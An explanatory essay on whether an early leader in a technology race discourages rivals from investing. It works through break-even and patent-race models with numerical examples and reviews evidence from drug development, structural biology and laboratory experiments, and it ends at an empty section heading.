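# Whether an early leader in a technology race discourages its rivals from investing

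## How a rival decides whether to keep investing

In a technology race, two or more developers work toward the same new product, and each gains more by finishing early. The developers may be drug companies, states building a weapon, or firms training advanced AI systems. The leader is the developer closest to the goal, or the first to have a product that works. A follower is a developer behind the leader that must decide whether to keep investing. When a leader succeeds, some followers give up, some carry on, and some spend more than before. Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for the drop in a developer's effort caused by being behind.

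Developers pay for research in stages. When one developer has a working product and a rival's project is only half finished, the rival must decide at its next budget meeting whether to pay for the next stage.

### The break-even condition

The simplest approach is to compare what the follower can expect to gain from here on with what it still has to pay. The prize is everything a developer gains by succeeding, such as profit, security or prestige. A follower continues if

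chance of success × prize still available > cost still to pay.

The left side is the expected return, and the whole inequality is the break-even condition. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021), a study of how drug companies react to news about competitors' drugs, uses nearly the same rule. A firm invests if p(V − c) − (1 − p)c > V̄, which simplifies to pV − c > V̄, where p is the chance of success, V is the payoff and c is the cost. V̄ is the outside option, or what the firm could earn by using the same money and people elsewhere. The condition above sets V̄ at zero, which keeps the examples simple but overstates the case for investing.

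For example, a follower might have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 200 units, with 40 units still to spend. Its expected return is 100, more than the 40 it has left to spend, so it invests. Then the leader releases a first adequate product, which meets most of the need, though later products may be better. The prize for the next entrant falls to 60. The follower's expected return drops to 30, less than the 40 it still has to spend, so it stops. Another follower with the same 50% chance but only 10 left to spend would continue.

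The money the two followers have already spent plays no part in this decision, because it is a sunk cost that they can't get back by stopping. Suppose each project costs 150 in total, and one follower has spent 110 and the other 140. The first loses 110 if it stops and expects to lose 120 if it finishes, because it would pay another 40 for an expected return of 30, so it should stop. The second loses 140 if it stops but expects to lose only 120 if it finishes, because it would pay just 10 more for the same return. It should finish, even though it will probably never recover its money and would not have started had it known what was coming.

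*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) presents a general model of projects that developers pay for stage by stage. Each stage's cost is sunk once paid, so the only cost that matters in deciding whether to continue is the expected cost of finishing. A follower with an advanced project is therefore harder to discourage, because little of that cost remains. Past spending matters only if the follower could recover part of it, say by selling a laboratory, and the recoverable part counts toward its outside option.

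Krieger finds that drug projects in the final stage of trials are less sensitive to all types of competitor news. He attributes this to the firm's own testing rather than to the remaining-cost effect. A firm that has run many tests has less uncertainty left, so it gives less weight to what happens to others.

### Why a follower may continue below break-even

The break-even condition is a little too strict, because a follower can pay for the next stage without committing to the rest. In the earlier example, the follower faced a prize of 60, a 50% chance of success and a cost of 40. If 5 of that cost pays for a test that settles whether the project works, the follower needs to spend the other 35 only when the test succeeds. Half the time it does, and the follower pays 35 for a prize of 60, a gain of 25; otherwise the follower stops. Running the test is therefore worth half of 25, minus 5, or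 7.5, so the follower should pay for it even though the project as a whole fails the break-even condition.

Roberts and Weitzman derive an exact rule for a special case. Let the final benefit follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let C be the expected cost of finishing. They assume that σ shrinks in proportion to C as the project advances. The developer should then continue if and only if

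C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The lowest mean at which continuing makes sense is always below C, and it falls as uncertainty grows. Once σ exceeds about 1.25 times C, it falls below zero: the developer should go on for a while even if the average outcome is worse than nothing, because it will have the chance to stop before any bad outcome arrives. A leader's success is therefore less likely to drive out a follower whose next step is cheap and informative than one that must commit everything at once.

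A project that passes the test can also run out of money. Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, found a significant increase in the share of drug projects that developers said they stopped for lack of funding. These terminations clustered when raising equity was becoming more expensive. A follower that quits soon after a leader's success may have quit because investors stopped funding it.

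### What a first product does to everyone else's sums

The leader's product can also encourage a rival to invest, by showing that the goal is achievable. Suppose another developer faces the same prize of 200 and the same cost of 40, but thinks the goal is probably out of reach and puts its chance of success at 10%. Its expected return is 20, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. When the leader's product appears, the prize shrinks to 60, but the developer raises its estimate of its chance to 80%. Its expected return is now 48, which is more than the cost, so it enters.

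The prize fell by more than two thirds, but the expected return more than doubled. The expected return rises whenever the chance of success grows by a larger factor than the prize shrinks, and here the factors were eight and about three and a third. The follower that started at 50% could not have gained that much, since its chance could at most double. It could still have stayed in if its chance had risen to two thirds, which is the break-even point with a prize of 60 and a cost of 40. It quit in the earlier example only because its chance was assumed to stay at 50%. That assumption is reasonable if the follower doubted its own team or method. If it mainly doubted whether anyone could reach the goal, the leader's product would have removed much of that doubt, and the follower might have continued.

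A first product, then, acts on its rivals in several ways at once.

An early leader takes part of the prize its rivals are competing for. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two players who each pay to learn whether a technology is feasible. It starts from the observation that the first company into mass production sells more than any late competitor. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list the usual sources of a leader's advantage as patents or secrecy, users' switching costs, and early access to hardware, data or research talent if these become scarce.

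**It raises the standard to beat.** Once a product is available, a new one must not only work but also be worth choosing over it. In medicine, for example, mid-stage trials often compare a new drug with the existing standard of care. Roberts and Weitzman allow for this by letting the benefit of a finished project be negative, since the new technology may turn out to be worth less than an existing substitute. If the higher standard cuts our follower's chance of success from 50% to 30%, its expected return on a prize of 60 is only 18, so even a follower that needs to spend only 20 more should stop.

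**A leader's success proves that the goal is feasible.** In Krieger's model, news about a competitor moves a firm's chance of success and its payoff in opposite directions. A competitor's failure leaves more of the market to the others, but it is also evidence that the technology may not work. Krieger tested which effect is stronger, using drug projects in mid-stage trials between 1997 and 2014. After a competitor with the same technology failed, the rate at which firms dropped their own projects rose by 23%. If the failed drug was also for the same disease, the rate more than doubled. Failures of drugs for the same disease that used a different technology had no effect on average. After a cancer drug from Incyte failed in 2018, NewLink Genetics and Bristol-Myers stopped trials of drugs that worked on the same target.

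In that industry, what firms learn from a rival's failure affects their investment more than the reduced competition does. However, this evidence covers only reactions to failures. Krieger's model assumes that good and bad news are equally informative, but his results do not establish that a success encourages rivals to invest as strongly as a failure discourages them.

**The leader's progress makes imitation cheaper.** A follower can free-ride on the leader's research and learn from the leader's customers what they want. If this reduces the follower's remaining cost from 40 to 25, an expected return of 30 is again enough to justify investing. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that moving late often has greater advantages than moving first, and they concede that AI may have no first-mover advantage. But imitation is not always cheap. Piazza and Zheng's *Innovate to Lead or Innovate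 to Prevail*, a model of economic growth, assumes that innovating costs a follower more the further it is behind the leader. Which assumption fits depends on how much of the leader's method a rival can work out from the product, and on whether the law allows the rival to use it.

Two of these effects push followers out of the race and two draw them in, but all four depend on followers knowing about the leader's success. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, a company that doesn't see its competitor's breakthrough keeps paying for research, and either wins a race for something that cannot work or leaves too late. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) finds that when firms can hide a success and leave whenever they like, an intermediate invention has no effect on the rival's payoff or incentives late in the race. Earlier economists had held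 that such an invention always helps the rival, through information or leaked technology. A product on sale is much harder to hide, so these findings apply mainly to progress inside the laboratory.

### When coming second still pays

In a winner-takes-all race, only the first to finish gets a prize. Once the leader finishes, every follower should stop investing, even the one with only 10 left to pay, because nothing is left to win. Our follower's remaining prize of 60 is possible only in a race where later finishers also gain something.

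Not all losers of a patent race drop out, even though patents are the usual example of winner-takes-all competition. *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), a trade-press article from IPWatchdog, reports that losers are almost three times as likely as winners to abandon their invention. Those that persist have to find a technical route around the winner's patent, which raises their remaining costs.

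Structural biology is further from winner-takes-all than scientists in the field believe. Teams work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database before publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races in which teams had independently solved the same structure. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or 44% of their combined total. Scientists surveyed in the field expected the losing paper to receive 59% fewer.

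A gap like that could decide whether a follower keeps investing, because the follower acts on what it believes the prize is worth, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prize of 200 is divided the way these citations are. Second place is then worth 44% of it, or 88, and a follower with a 50% chance of getting it expects a return of 44. That is just above the cost of 40, so it continues. If it instead believes in the 59% penalty, it puts its share at about 29%, expects a return of 29, and quits.

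Second place may also be worth more to some followers than to others. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one in Hill and Stein's data, the winner received only 46% of the citations, so the prominent laboratory was cited more despite losing. Followers can also change their goals. Teams that lost the race before finishing their own project took 1.4 years longer to deposit their structures than teams beaten at the end. The teams beaten earlier tended to add further structures, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's result in their own work. These findings probably overstate how well followers adapt, since a team that gave up without depositing anything would not be in the data.

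Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development could be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and never reach an endpoint. The company with the first product would then lead only for a while, and a follower would be investing to compete in the next round. Followers may still stop investing, though. Askell and colleagues also cite work finding that perpetual races tend to collapse into a monopoly held by the leader.

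### Whether it is good or bad that rivals stop

Whether deterring a rival is good or bad for society depends on what the rival would have made. If our follower was going to make a near copy of the leader's product, its exit saves 40 that would have brought society very little benefit. If it was going to make a cheaper product, or one that helps people the leader's product does not, its exit is a loss.

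*Patent races* (2014), a post on IPdigIT, a blog about the economics of intellectual property, cites the economist Suzanne Scotchmer's argument that races raise the probability of an innovation when inventors have different ideas for solving the problem. The post also notes that winner-takes-all prizes can cause wasteful duplication. Secrecy makes this waste worse. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) points out that firms gain when competitors work in the wrong direction, so they keep quiet about their dead ends, and others spend money exploring them again. The savings can be large when the information does come out. Krieger's rough estimate is that learning from competitors' failures redirected more than two billion dollars of drug research.

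*Competition and Attrition in Drug Development* (Khmelnitskaya, 2021) estimates how often competition leads firms to drop a drug, and how much this reduces the supply of new drugs. Firms rarely disclose why they drop a drug, so Khmelnitskaya used a model to separate clinical failures from strategic withdrawals, where competition had made it unprofitable to continue. Strategic withdrawals made up 8.4% of all terminations on average and as much as 35% for some diseases. In her simulations, new drugs would reach patients at a 23% higher rate without these withdrawals. This figure doesn't measure how much the new drugs improve on existing ones, so some of the additional drugs could be near copies.

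The law should not necessarily guarantee a reward to whoever comes second. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, compare a system in which the winner keeps the whole market with one in which it must share with later independent inventors. Sharing may turn the race into a waiting game and invite wasteful duplicate research. In their model, winner-takes-all performs better in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

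A rival's decision also depends on what else it could invest in, which is the outside option V̄. *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2022) reports that drug companies moved new development away from diseases for which cheap generic drugs already served patients well. They also shifted from chemical-based products toward biologic ones.

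## When a small head start makes a rival quit in patent race models

Rivals also have to decide whether to invest before anyone has succeeded, when each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. For example, a follower might keep investing in the hope that the leader will give up first. Economists study these decisions with models of patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery wins a patent. In some models every firm competes until the end, while in others a firm that would have to start one day after its rival does best not to start at all.

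### Races in which nobody can be ahead

The earliest of these models date from about 1980. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compares versions by Loury, by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, by Lee and Wilde, and by Reinganum. All of them describe discovery with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A firm researching at rate x has a hazard rate of x, and its chance of discovery by time t is 1 − e^(−xt).

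In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm pays a yearly cost c(x) until somebody wins. If the patent is worth V, the discount rate is r, and X is the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, the race is worth

(xV − c(x)) / (r + X)

to the firm, minus any fixed cost of entering. The top line is the yearly expected gain less the yearly cost. The firm divides by X as well as r because those yearly amounts stop as soon as anyone makes the discovery.

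This formula does not include past research. If two firms do research at the same rate, one that has searched for ten years without success has the same chance of a discovery next year as one that began this morning. That is a fair description of a search in which earlier attempts don't affect the odds of later ones, but it means that no firm can drive another out by pulling ahead. Vickers points out that nobody can sensibly call one of these firms "ahead" of the other, so the models are not really models of races.

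Firms in these models respond to how many rivals they have. In Loury's version, where each firm pays for all its research upfront, more entrants lead each firm to do less research, although the total rises. In Lee and Wilde's version, more entrants lead each firm to work faster. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a race with more firms is also shorter, so a firm can spend more per year and still spend less overall. Reinganum's version lets firms adjust their research to each other's accumulated knowledge, but in equilibrium, where no firm could do better by changing its own plan, they ignore that knowledge because it doesn't affect who will win.

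### Why the later starter quits at once

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues changed this assumption in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). Later papers on AI competition, such as *Racing to Ruin* (2026), cite their work. In their basic model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, the total time it has spent on research. Two equally capable firms, one of which starts earlier, can each do research at a fixed yearly cost or quit for good. A firm racing alone would expect a profit, but both firms would expect a loss if they kept going until one made the discovery.

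Suppose the patent is worth 100, research costs 7 a year, there is no discounting, and a firm's hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.01 with each year of experience. A lone firm would need 12.5 years on average to succeed, so it would spend about 88 and make a profit of 12. If two firms started together and neither quit, one would succeed after 8.9 years on average. Each would spend about 62 for an even chance of winning 100, and so would lose 12 on average.

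If one firm started a month before the other and both kept going, the follower would still win 49.6% of the time. Yet Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this race has only one equilibrium, in which the leader does research until it makes the discovery and the follower never starts.

The proof works backward from late in the race. Because experience makes research more productive, a firm that has worked long enough can expect at least to break even from then on, even if its rival never quits. In the example, the leader reaches that point after about two years and then has no reason to quit. The follower would reach it about six weeks later. When the leader reaches its break-even point, the follower still expects to lose money by staying and can no longer hope that the leader will leave, so the follower quits.

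The day before, the leader will not quit, because it will have the race to itself the next day. The follower knows that it will quit the next day, so staying gains it only the chance of making the discovery that day. That chance isn't worth the cost, because with just under two years of experience the follower has a hazard rate below 0.02, so its research brings in less than 2 a year and costs 7. It therefore quits a day earlier. The same argument applies to every earlier day, back to the start.

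Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter used in mathematics for an arbitrarily small quantity. A head start of a day would work as well as one of a month, because the leader would still reach safety first. The follower's chance of winning can be almost as good as the leader's, but one firm must leave, and the head start determines which one.

With a patent worth 100 and these hazard rates, a head start makes a rival quit only if research costs between about 5.6 and 8 a year. In that range, the patent is worth enough to support one firm but not two. Below it, both firms can race at a profit, so a head start drives nobody out. Above it, even a lone firm would lose money.

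The result also depends on neither firm being able to commit to staying in the race. If the follower could promise to continue whatever happened, and the leader believed it, the leader would face a certain loss and would leave. Fudenberg and colleagues rule this out by counting only threats that a firm would want to carry out when the time came. A small lead should not be expected to make a developer quit if its backers really will pay any price.

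### How research in stages lets a follower overtake

In the basic model, a follower can win by luck but can never take the lead, because both firms gain experience at the same speed and the follower is always a month behind. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a follower will stay in the race only if it has some hope of leapfrogging, their term for moving from behind to being the favourite.

Dividing the research into stages makes leapfrogging possible. Following Roberts and Weitzman, Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable product. A less experienced firm may get lucky, make the preliminary invention first, and become the leader. In their model, its rival finds out immediately.

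Here is an example with constant hazard rates. The patent is worth 100, and the discount rate is 0.05. A firm in the second stage has a hazard rate of 0.2 and pays 5 a year. If it is alone, its position is worth

(0.2 × 100 − 5) / (0.05 + 0.2) = 15 / 0.25 = 60.

If two firms are in the second stage, either may end the race, so each position is worth only

15 / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 15 / 0.45 = 33.3.

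Suppose the leader has made the preliminary invention and the follower has not. The follower's hazard rate in the first stage is also 0.2, and reaching the second stage alongside the leader is worth 33.3 to it. Its research therefore brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 a year, so it continues if its yearly cost is 5 and quits if the cost is 8. If the patent is worth 200, reaching the second stage is worth 35/0.45, or 77.8. The follower's expected gain rises to 15.6 a year, and it continues even at a cost of 8.

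Paying year by year again makes the follower harder to drive out, this time because it stops paying if the leader wins. With a yearly cost of 5, continuing is worth 3.7 to the follower. If it instead had to pay for the whole first stage up front, the price would be 20, the present value of paying 5 a year until it finished the stage. Its expected return would be only 14.8, because the leader might win first, so it would quit.

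The leader would much prefer the follower to quit, because its position would then be worth 60, compared with about 48 if the follower carries on.

Staged research can also bring two firms into a race that has room for only one at the end. Raise the first-stage cost to 10 a year. Two firms that both raced to the very end would now each lose about 4, so the condition behind ε-preemption holds. But both firms start anyway. Each has a hazard rate of 0.2 for reaching a position worth 60, which is an expected gain of 12 a year, and whichever firm misses out will quit as soon as the other succeeds. The exit comes at the breakthrough rather than on the first day. (At a cost of 8, two firms could have raced to the end at a small profit, and the one that fell behind would still quit once its rival broke through.)

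If experience also raises the hazard rate in the first stage, a follower may compete for a while and then quit. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute this to the falling value of reaching the second stage first. Early in the race, a follower that makes the preliminary invention first drives out the leader and has the second stage to itself. After a certain date, the leader has enough first-stage experience to carry on even if overtaken, so winning the first stage is worth less to the follower, which may no longer find it worth trying. Depending on the costs, the follower quits at the start, quits at that date, or continues beyond it.

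### When firms see each other's progress late

A follower can also catch up if the leader does not notice the follower's move in time. Fudenberg and colleagues show this in a race without luck, where the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's latest move only after the period ends.

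A follower two or more steps behind quits. Two firms that are level both hurry, unless the finish is still far off. The interesting case is a follower one step behind.

Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can draw level by taking two, paying 20 for an even chance at the patent, which is an expected return of 50. But if the leader also takes two steps, it finishes with more knowledge and wins the patent outright. A leader that was certain to take two steps would make the follower quit, but then the leader would need to take only one. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. The leader takes one step 40% of the time and two steps 60% of the time, while the follower quits 76% of the time and takes two steps 24% of the time.

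The follower's expected profit is zero, since a 40% chance of an expected return of 50 just covers the cost of 20. Being one step behind makes the race worthless to it, even though it sometimes keeps going. Fudenberg and colleagues expect followers to do better than this when discovery is uncertain and the information lag is long.

Better information about rivals makes small leads more decisive. If firms could observe each other twice as often, the largest gap at which a follower still competes would be half as big. As the lag in observing rivals shrinks toward zero, any lead makes the follower quit. But a longer lag can also help the leader, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms in which it lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

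Once the follower quits, the leader slows down to one step per period, because hurrying is inefficient and it no longer has a rival. Society saves the cost of duplicated research but gets the invention later.

### When followers ease off instead

Many firms can reduce a research budget without closing the project. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, let two firms choose how hard to work as the race unfolds. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap between them narrows.

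Vickers worked out a small example in his thesis, in which the first firm to complete a given number of stages wins a prize of V. A firm's effort is its hazard rate for completing its current stage, and effort x costs ½x² per unit of time. The table shows what happens when the leader has one stage left. The last figure in the right-hand column comes from applying his method to the third row.

| Stages the follower has left | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
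|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 0.667V | 0.667V | 50% |
| 2 | 0.378V | 0.250V | 80% |
| 3 | 0.170V | 0.069V | 94% |

A follower with three stages left still does some research, but less than a quarter of the 0.299V it would do if its rival also had three left. The leader also does less research, and when it is two stages ahead, it does about a quarter of what it would in a level race.

In this model, the follower never quits, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. Real projects often have a minimum cost, such as keeping a laboratory open or a clinical trial running. A follower facing such a cost would probably quit at a point where Vickers's follower only eases off. Discouraged followers can therefore cut back gradually in one industry and quit suddenly in another, even if the incentives are similar.

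Rasmusen's *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989), a draft he later abandoned because so many similar papers were appearing, gives a helpful explanation of why the leader works harder. A follower that catches up gains a better position, but it also brings on a more intense contest and will have to spend more from then on. A leader that stays ahead keeps its position and avoids that contest, so winning the next stage is worth more to the leader. In the final period of his model, there is no later contest to avoid, and the two firms work equally hard.

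Other models give similar results. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that the leader in a two-stage race does research more intensively, and that both firms increase their effort if the follower catches up. *Racing Under Uncertainty* extends the Harris and Vickers model to firms that may differ from each other and finds a similar discouragement effect in some cases. But these models share so many assumptions that their agreement is weak evidence about real firms, and a laboratory test, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory only limited support.

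### When the follower works harder

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objects to how these models treat past work. In a race like Harris and Vickers's, research counts toward the next discovery only once it completes a stage, so a firm that has spent years on its current stage is no closer to finishing than one that has just begun it. Each stage therefore keeps the memoryless assumption from the models of about 1980.

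Doraszelski gives each firm a stock of knowledge that grows with research and may fade as staff leave. The firm's hazard rate is

λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current effort and z is its stock of knowledge. The numbers λ and γ measure how much current and past research contribute, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less valuable as the stock grows. Setting γ to zero brings back the models of about 1980.

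When γ is positive, a firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of making the discovery even if it does little new research, so it tends to cut back. The follower lacks this advantage and eventually does more research than the leader. Early in the race the follower may still do less, but only if extra knowledge becomes more valuable as the stock grows. Competition is also not always most intense when the firms are level. Doraszelski could not solve the model with algebra, so he computed numerical examples and checked that their logic carried over to other values.

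This contradicts Harris and Vickers on who works harder, but it undermines the 1983 result on quitting much less, because a firm in Doraszelski's model never has to choose between paying a substantial yearly cost and leaving the race. It can cut its research spending to zero and can still win with what it already knows.

Doraszelski's historical examples can also be read in more than one way. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. But the project had been ahead, and Harris and Vickers predict that a leader will speed up when a challenger closes in. Celera's behaviour fits Doraszelski's model better, since it began as the underdog, invested heavily and, by his account, won by completing a draft in 2000.

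### Secret progress

Most of these models assume that firms know who is ahead. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study two firms that know each other's research budgets but not each other's results. Each firm's invention improves at random moments, and the firm keeps these improvements secret until it files for a patent, which ends the race. Waiting might produce a more valuable invention, but the other firm might file first.

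If the firms could see each other's inventions, one would be willing to patent a modest invention to avoid being beaten, so the other would be willing to patent an even more modest one to file first, and so on. Secrecy interrupts this process because neither firm knows whether the other is close to filing. Each firm sets a minimum value for an invention it would patent, and gradually lowers that minimum as the race goes on and it worries more that its rival is about to file. Races last longer on average than they would if progress were public.

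Stronger patents make the current invention worth more, but they also make it more rewarding to wait for a better one. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the second effect can outweigh the first when research is expensive compared with the cost of developing the invention into a product, so stronger patents do not necessarily make firms act sooner.

No firm quits in their model, because they assume that every firm could always profit by patenting what it has. Their result is about how long a leader waits before claiming its prize. But secrecy can also affect whether a firm quits. In the two-stage example, a follower with a yearly cost of 8 may keep paying if it doesn't learn of the leader's preliminary invention.

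A leader might therefore want to announce its breakthrough, which would raise the value of its position from about 48 to 60. The announcement would have to be credible and reveal nothing that helped the rival catch up. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, firms stop disclosing intermediate successes after a certain point in the race.

### Two firms, one prize and no way back

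The models usually have only two firms, which makes followers look more persistent than they might be in a crowded field. Suppose two rivals have already reached the second stage of the earlier example. If the follower joined them, its position would be worth 15/0.65, or 23.1, instead of 33.3, so its expected gain from first-stage research would fall to 4.6 a year. A follower with a yearly cost of 5 would quit, although it would have stayed in against one leader.

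A second prize can keep the follower in the race. If a firm that had reached the second stage received 20 even when its rival won the patent, being in that stage alongside the leader would be worth 19/0.45, or 42.2. The follower's expected gain would rise to 8.4 a year, just above its cost of 8, so it would stay in. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that prizes for winning individual rounds can keep effort up after one side has fallen behind. Uncertainty about the cost of effort may do the same.

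The prize can also change while firms are deciding. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models a patent whose value rises and falls at random. Since a firm cannot undo its investment, even one without rivals should wait until the patent is worth comfortably more than the break-even value. With a hazard rate of 0.2, a discount rate of 5%, and a patent whose value has no trend and a yearly volatility of 20%, the firm would break even if it invested when the patent was worth 1.25 times the cost of the project, but the paper's formula implies that it should wait until the patent is worth 2.3 times the cost.

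Weeds finds two kinds of outcome when two firms compete. In one, one firm invests early while the other waits for the patent to become more valuable. If the leader hasn't succeeded by the time the follower invests, the two are equally likely to win from then on. In the other, both firms wait longer than a lone firm would, because each knows that investing would prompt the other to invest too. An observer could easily mistake either kind of waiting for discouragement.

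The firms in the 1983 models are also equally good at research, and they know it. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that if firms did not know how efficient their rivals were, they might compete until it became clear which was stronger. Harris and Vickers allowed for known differences between players in an earlier model where luck plays no part, which Vickers describes in his thesis. Two players take turns investing to move toward a finishing line, and one gives up when the other is far enough ahead. The lead needed depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A player who is behind can make the leader give up if it values the prize so much more that it would outspend any reasonable effort by the leader.

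According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), whether the leader's research also helps the follower depends on patents, reverse engineering and knowledge spillovers. In the two-stage example, a small spillover could change the outcome. If spillovers raised the follower's first-stage hazard rate from 0.2 to 0.25, its expected gain would be 8.3 a year, so it would stay in the race at a cost of 8.

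Finally, a firm that stops research in the 1983 model can never return. Fudenberg and colleagues note that they could drop this rule in a race with a fixed number of periods, since a firm that pauses only falls further behind. That reasoning holds when nothing changes except the firms' own experience, but outside the model, the leader may fail a safety test or the market may grow. A follower that can cheaply keep its core team and data may then do better to pause than to quit, and a leader that knows this has less freedom to slow down. How much less depends on how quickly the follower could restart and how much knowledge it would lose in the meantime.

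## Whether followers give up in laboratory races and in the disk drive industry

Economists can test these models by paying people to race against each other. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize, the costs and the head start, which rules out other reasons for a follower to quit, such as a failed product or the loss of its investors. Evidence from real industries is harder to interpret, but the firms have far more at stake.

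### Followers slow down, but many keep going

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people run ten races each, with a new random opponent every time. The rules resemble those of the race without luck that Fudenberg and colleagues described. The first player to reach 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20, and the players split it if they finished in the same round. In each round, both players decided at the same time whether to buy nothing, one point for 0.2, or two points for 0.8. If both bought something, each also got a free point, which represents what firms learn from each other's research. Players could see each other's points and past choices.

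Some pairs started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead. In theory, level players should both buy two points every round. Starting from zero, they finish together after six rounds, and each pays 4.8, collects half the prize and keeps 5.2. If one player starts with two points and the other with none, the follower should buy nothing. The leader can then buy one point a round for 14 rounds, paying 2.8 and keeping 17.2.

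In the experiment, players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. In the longer races, players bought an average of 1.65 points a round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. In the shorter races, where everyone started with at least 8 points, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. Players therefore worked hardest when level and least when behind, as the theory predicts, but followers did much more than the theory recommends. A follower two or more points behind should have bought nothing at all. (With a gap of exactly one point, the theory does allow a follower to try to catch up, so some of this effort may have been sensible.)

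Followers became less persistent with practice. Half the sessions began with the five long races and half with the five short ones.

| Races | Follower | Leader | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long races, played first | 1.10 | 1.58 | 1.63 |
| Short races, played second | 0.95 | 1.62 | 1.85 |
| Short races, played first | 0.97 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Long races, played second | 0.59 | 1.36 | 1.68 |

Followers eased off whether the races got shorter or longer halfway through a session, so the change in length can't explain why they did. They probably learned from repeated races that chasing the leader was rarely profitable, and a company that enters one such race in a decade doesn't get that practice.

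Followers also bought about one more point in a round if they had received the free point in the previous round. Kassab and Xie conclude that learning from a rival gives players a reason to invest. But a follower received the free point only if it bought something itself, so the comparison is partly between followers who were still trying and followers who had already stopped.

An earlier experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), found less difference between leaders and followers. It tested the Harris and Vickers model, in which luck affects how fast each player advances. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The model also predicts that the leader will do almost all the investing as the gap widens, but this did not happen. The experiment had only 36 subjects, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

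### Some followers quit and others go all out

Followers' average investment doesn't show how many of them gave up. If followers invest half as much as leaders on average, they may all have cut back, or half of them may have quit while the others carried on as before.

Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, found that followers often chose either very low or very high effort. In their experiment, 96 students in Zurich competed in pairs over two periods. In each period, a student chose an effort between 0 and 55, and the computer added a random number to produce a score. In one version, a single prize of 300 points went to the student with the higher total score. Both students saw the first scores before choosing their second effort.

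Effort became more expensive as students chose more of it, and an effort of 55 cost about 100 points. In theory, the leader and the follower should choose the same effort in the second period, because one more unit changes the odds by the same amount for both. That amount shrinks as the gap grows, since effort is then less likely to decide the result. The paper's formula is

effort = f(gap) × 300 / 0.066,

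where f is the density of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40, which describes the difference in the two students' luck. Level students should choose about 45, students who are 40 points apart should choose about 27, and students who are 80 points apart should choose about 6.

Students reduced their effort as the gap grew, and followers reduced theirs faster than leaders. Each extra point in the gap lowered the leader's effort by 0.27 on average and the follower's by 0.43. Overall, 24% of followers chose zero effort and 23% chose the maximum. Among leaders, 16% chose the maximum.

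The size of the gap explains much of this split. Among the half of followers who were further behind, around 40% gave up and just under 20% chose the maximum effort. Among those closer to the leader, fewer than 10% gave up and around 30% chose the maximum. Klein and Schmutzler suggest that students also differed in how much they enjoyed winning, so the same gap led some to give up and others to work hard. The cap on effort may have made followers look more discouraged than they were, since more followers than leaders reached it.

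In another version, Klein and Schmutzler offered a separate prize of 150 in each period and ignored the first scores when awarding the second prize. Followers chose about 6 units more effort than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period. With the single prize, they had chosen about 2 units less. Followers had the same chance as leaders of winning the second prize, so they had no reason to be discouraged, but they had no financial reason to work harder either. Klein and Schmutzler call the followers' extra effort a revenge effect.

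A follower's investment also depends on what it gains by catching up. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested a theory of firms that advance one step at a time. In such theories, two level firms in strong competition undercut each other and earn little. They therefore have a good reason to pull ahead, but a follower gains little by drawing level. In the experiment, stronger competition raised investment by level firms and lowered it by followers, particularly when the time horizon was short. A follower with more time can hope to catch up and then take the lead.

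### When followers learn that they are behind

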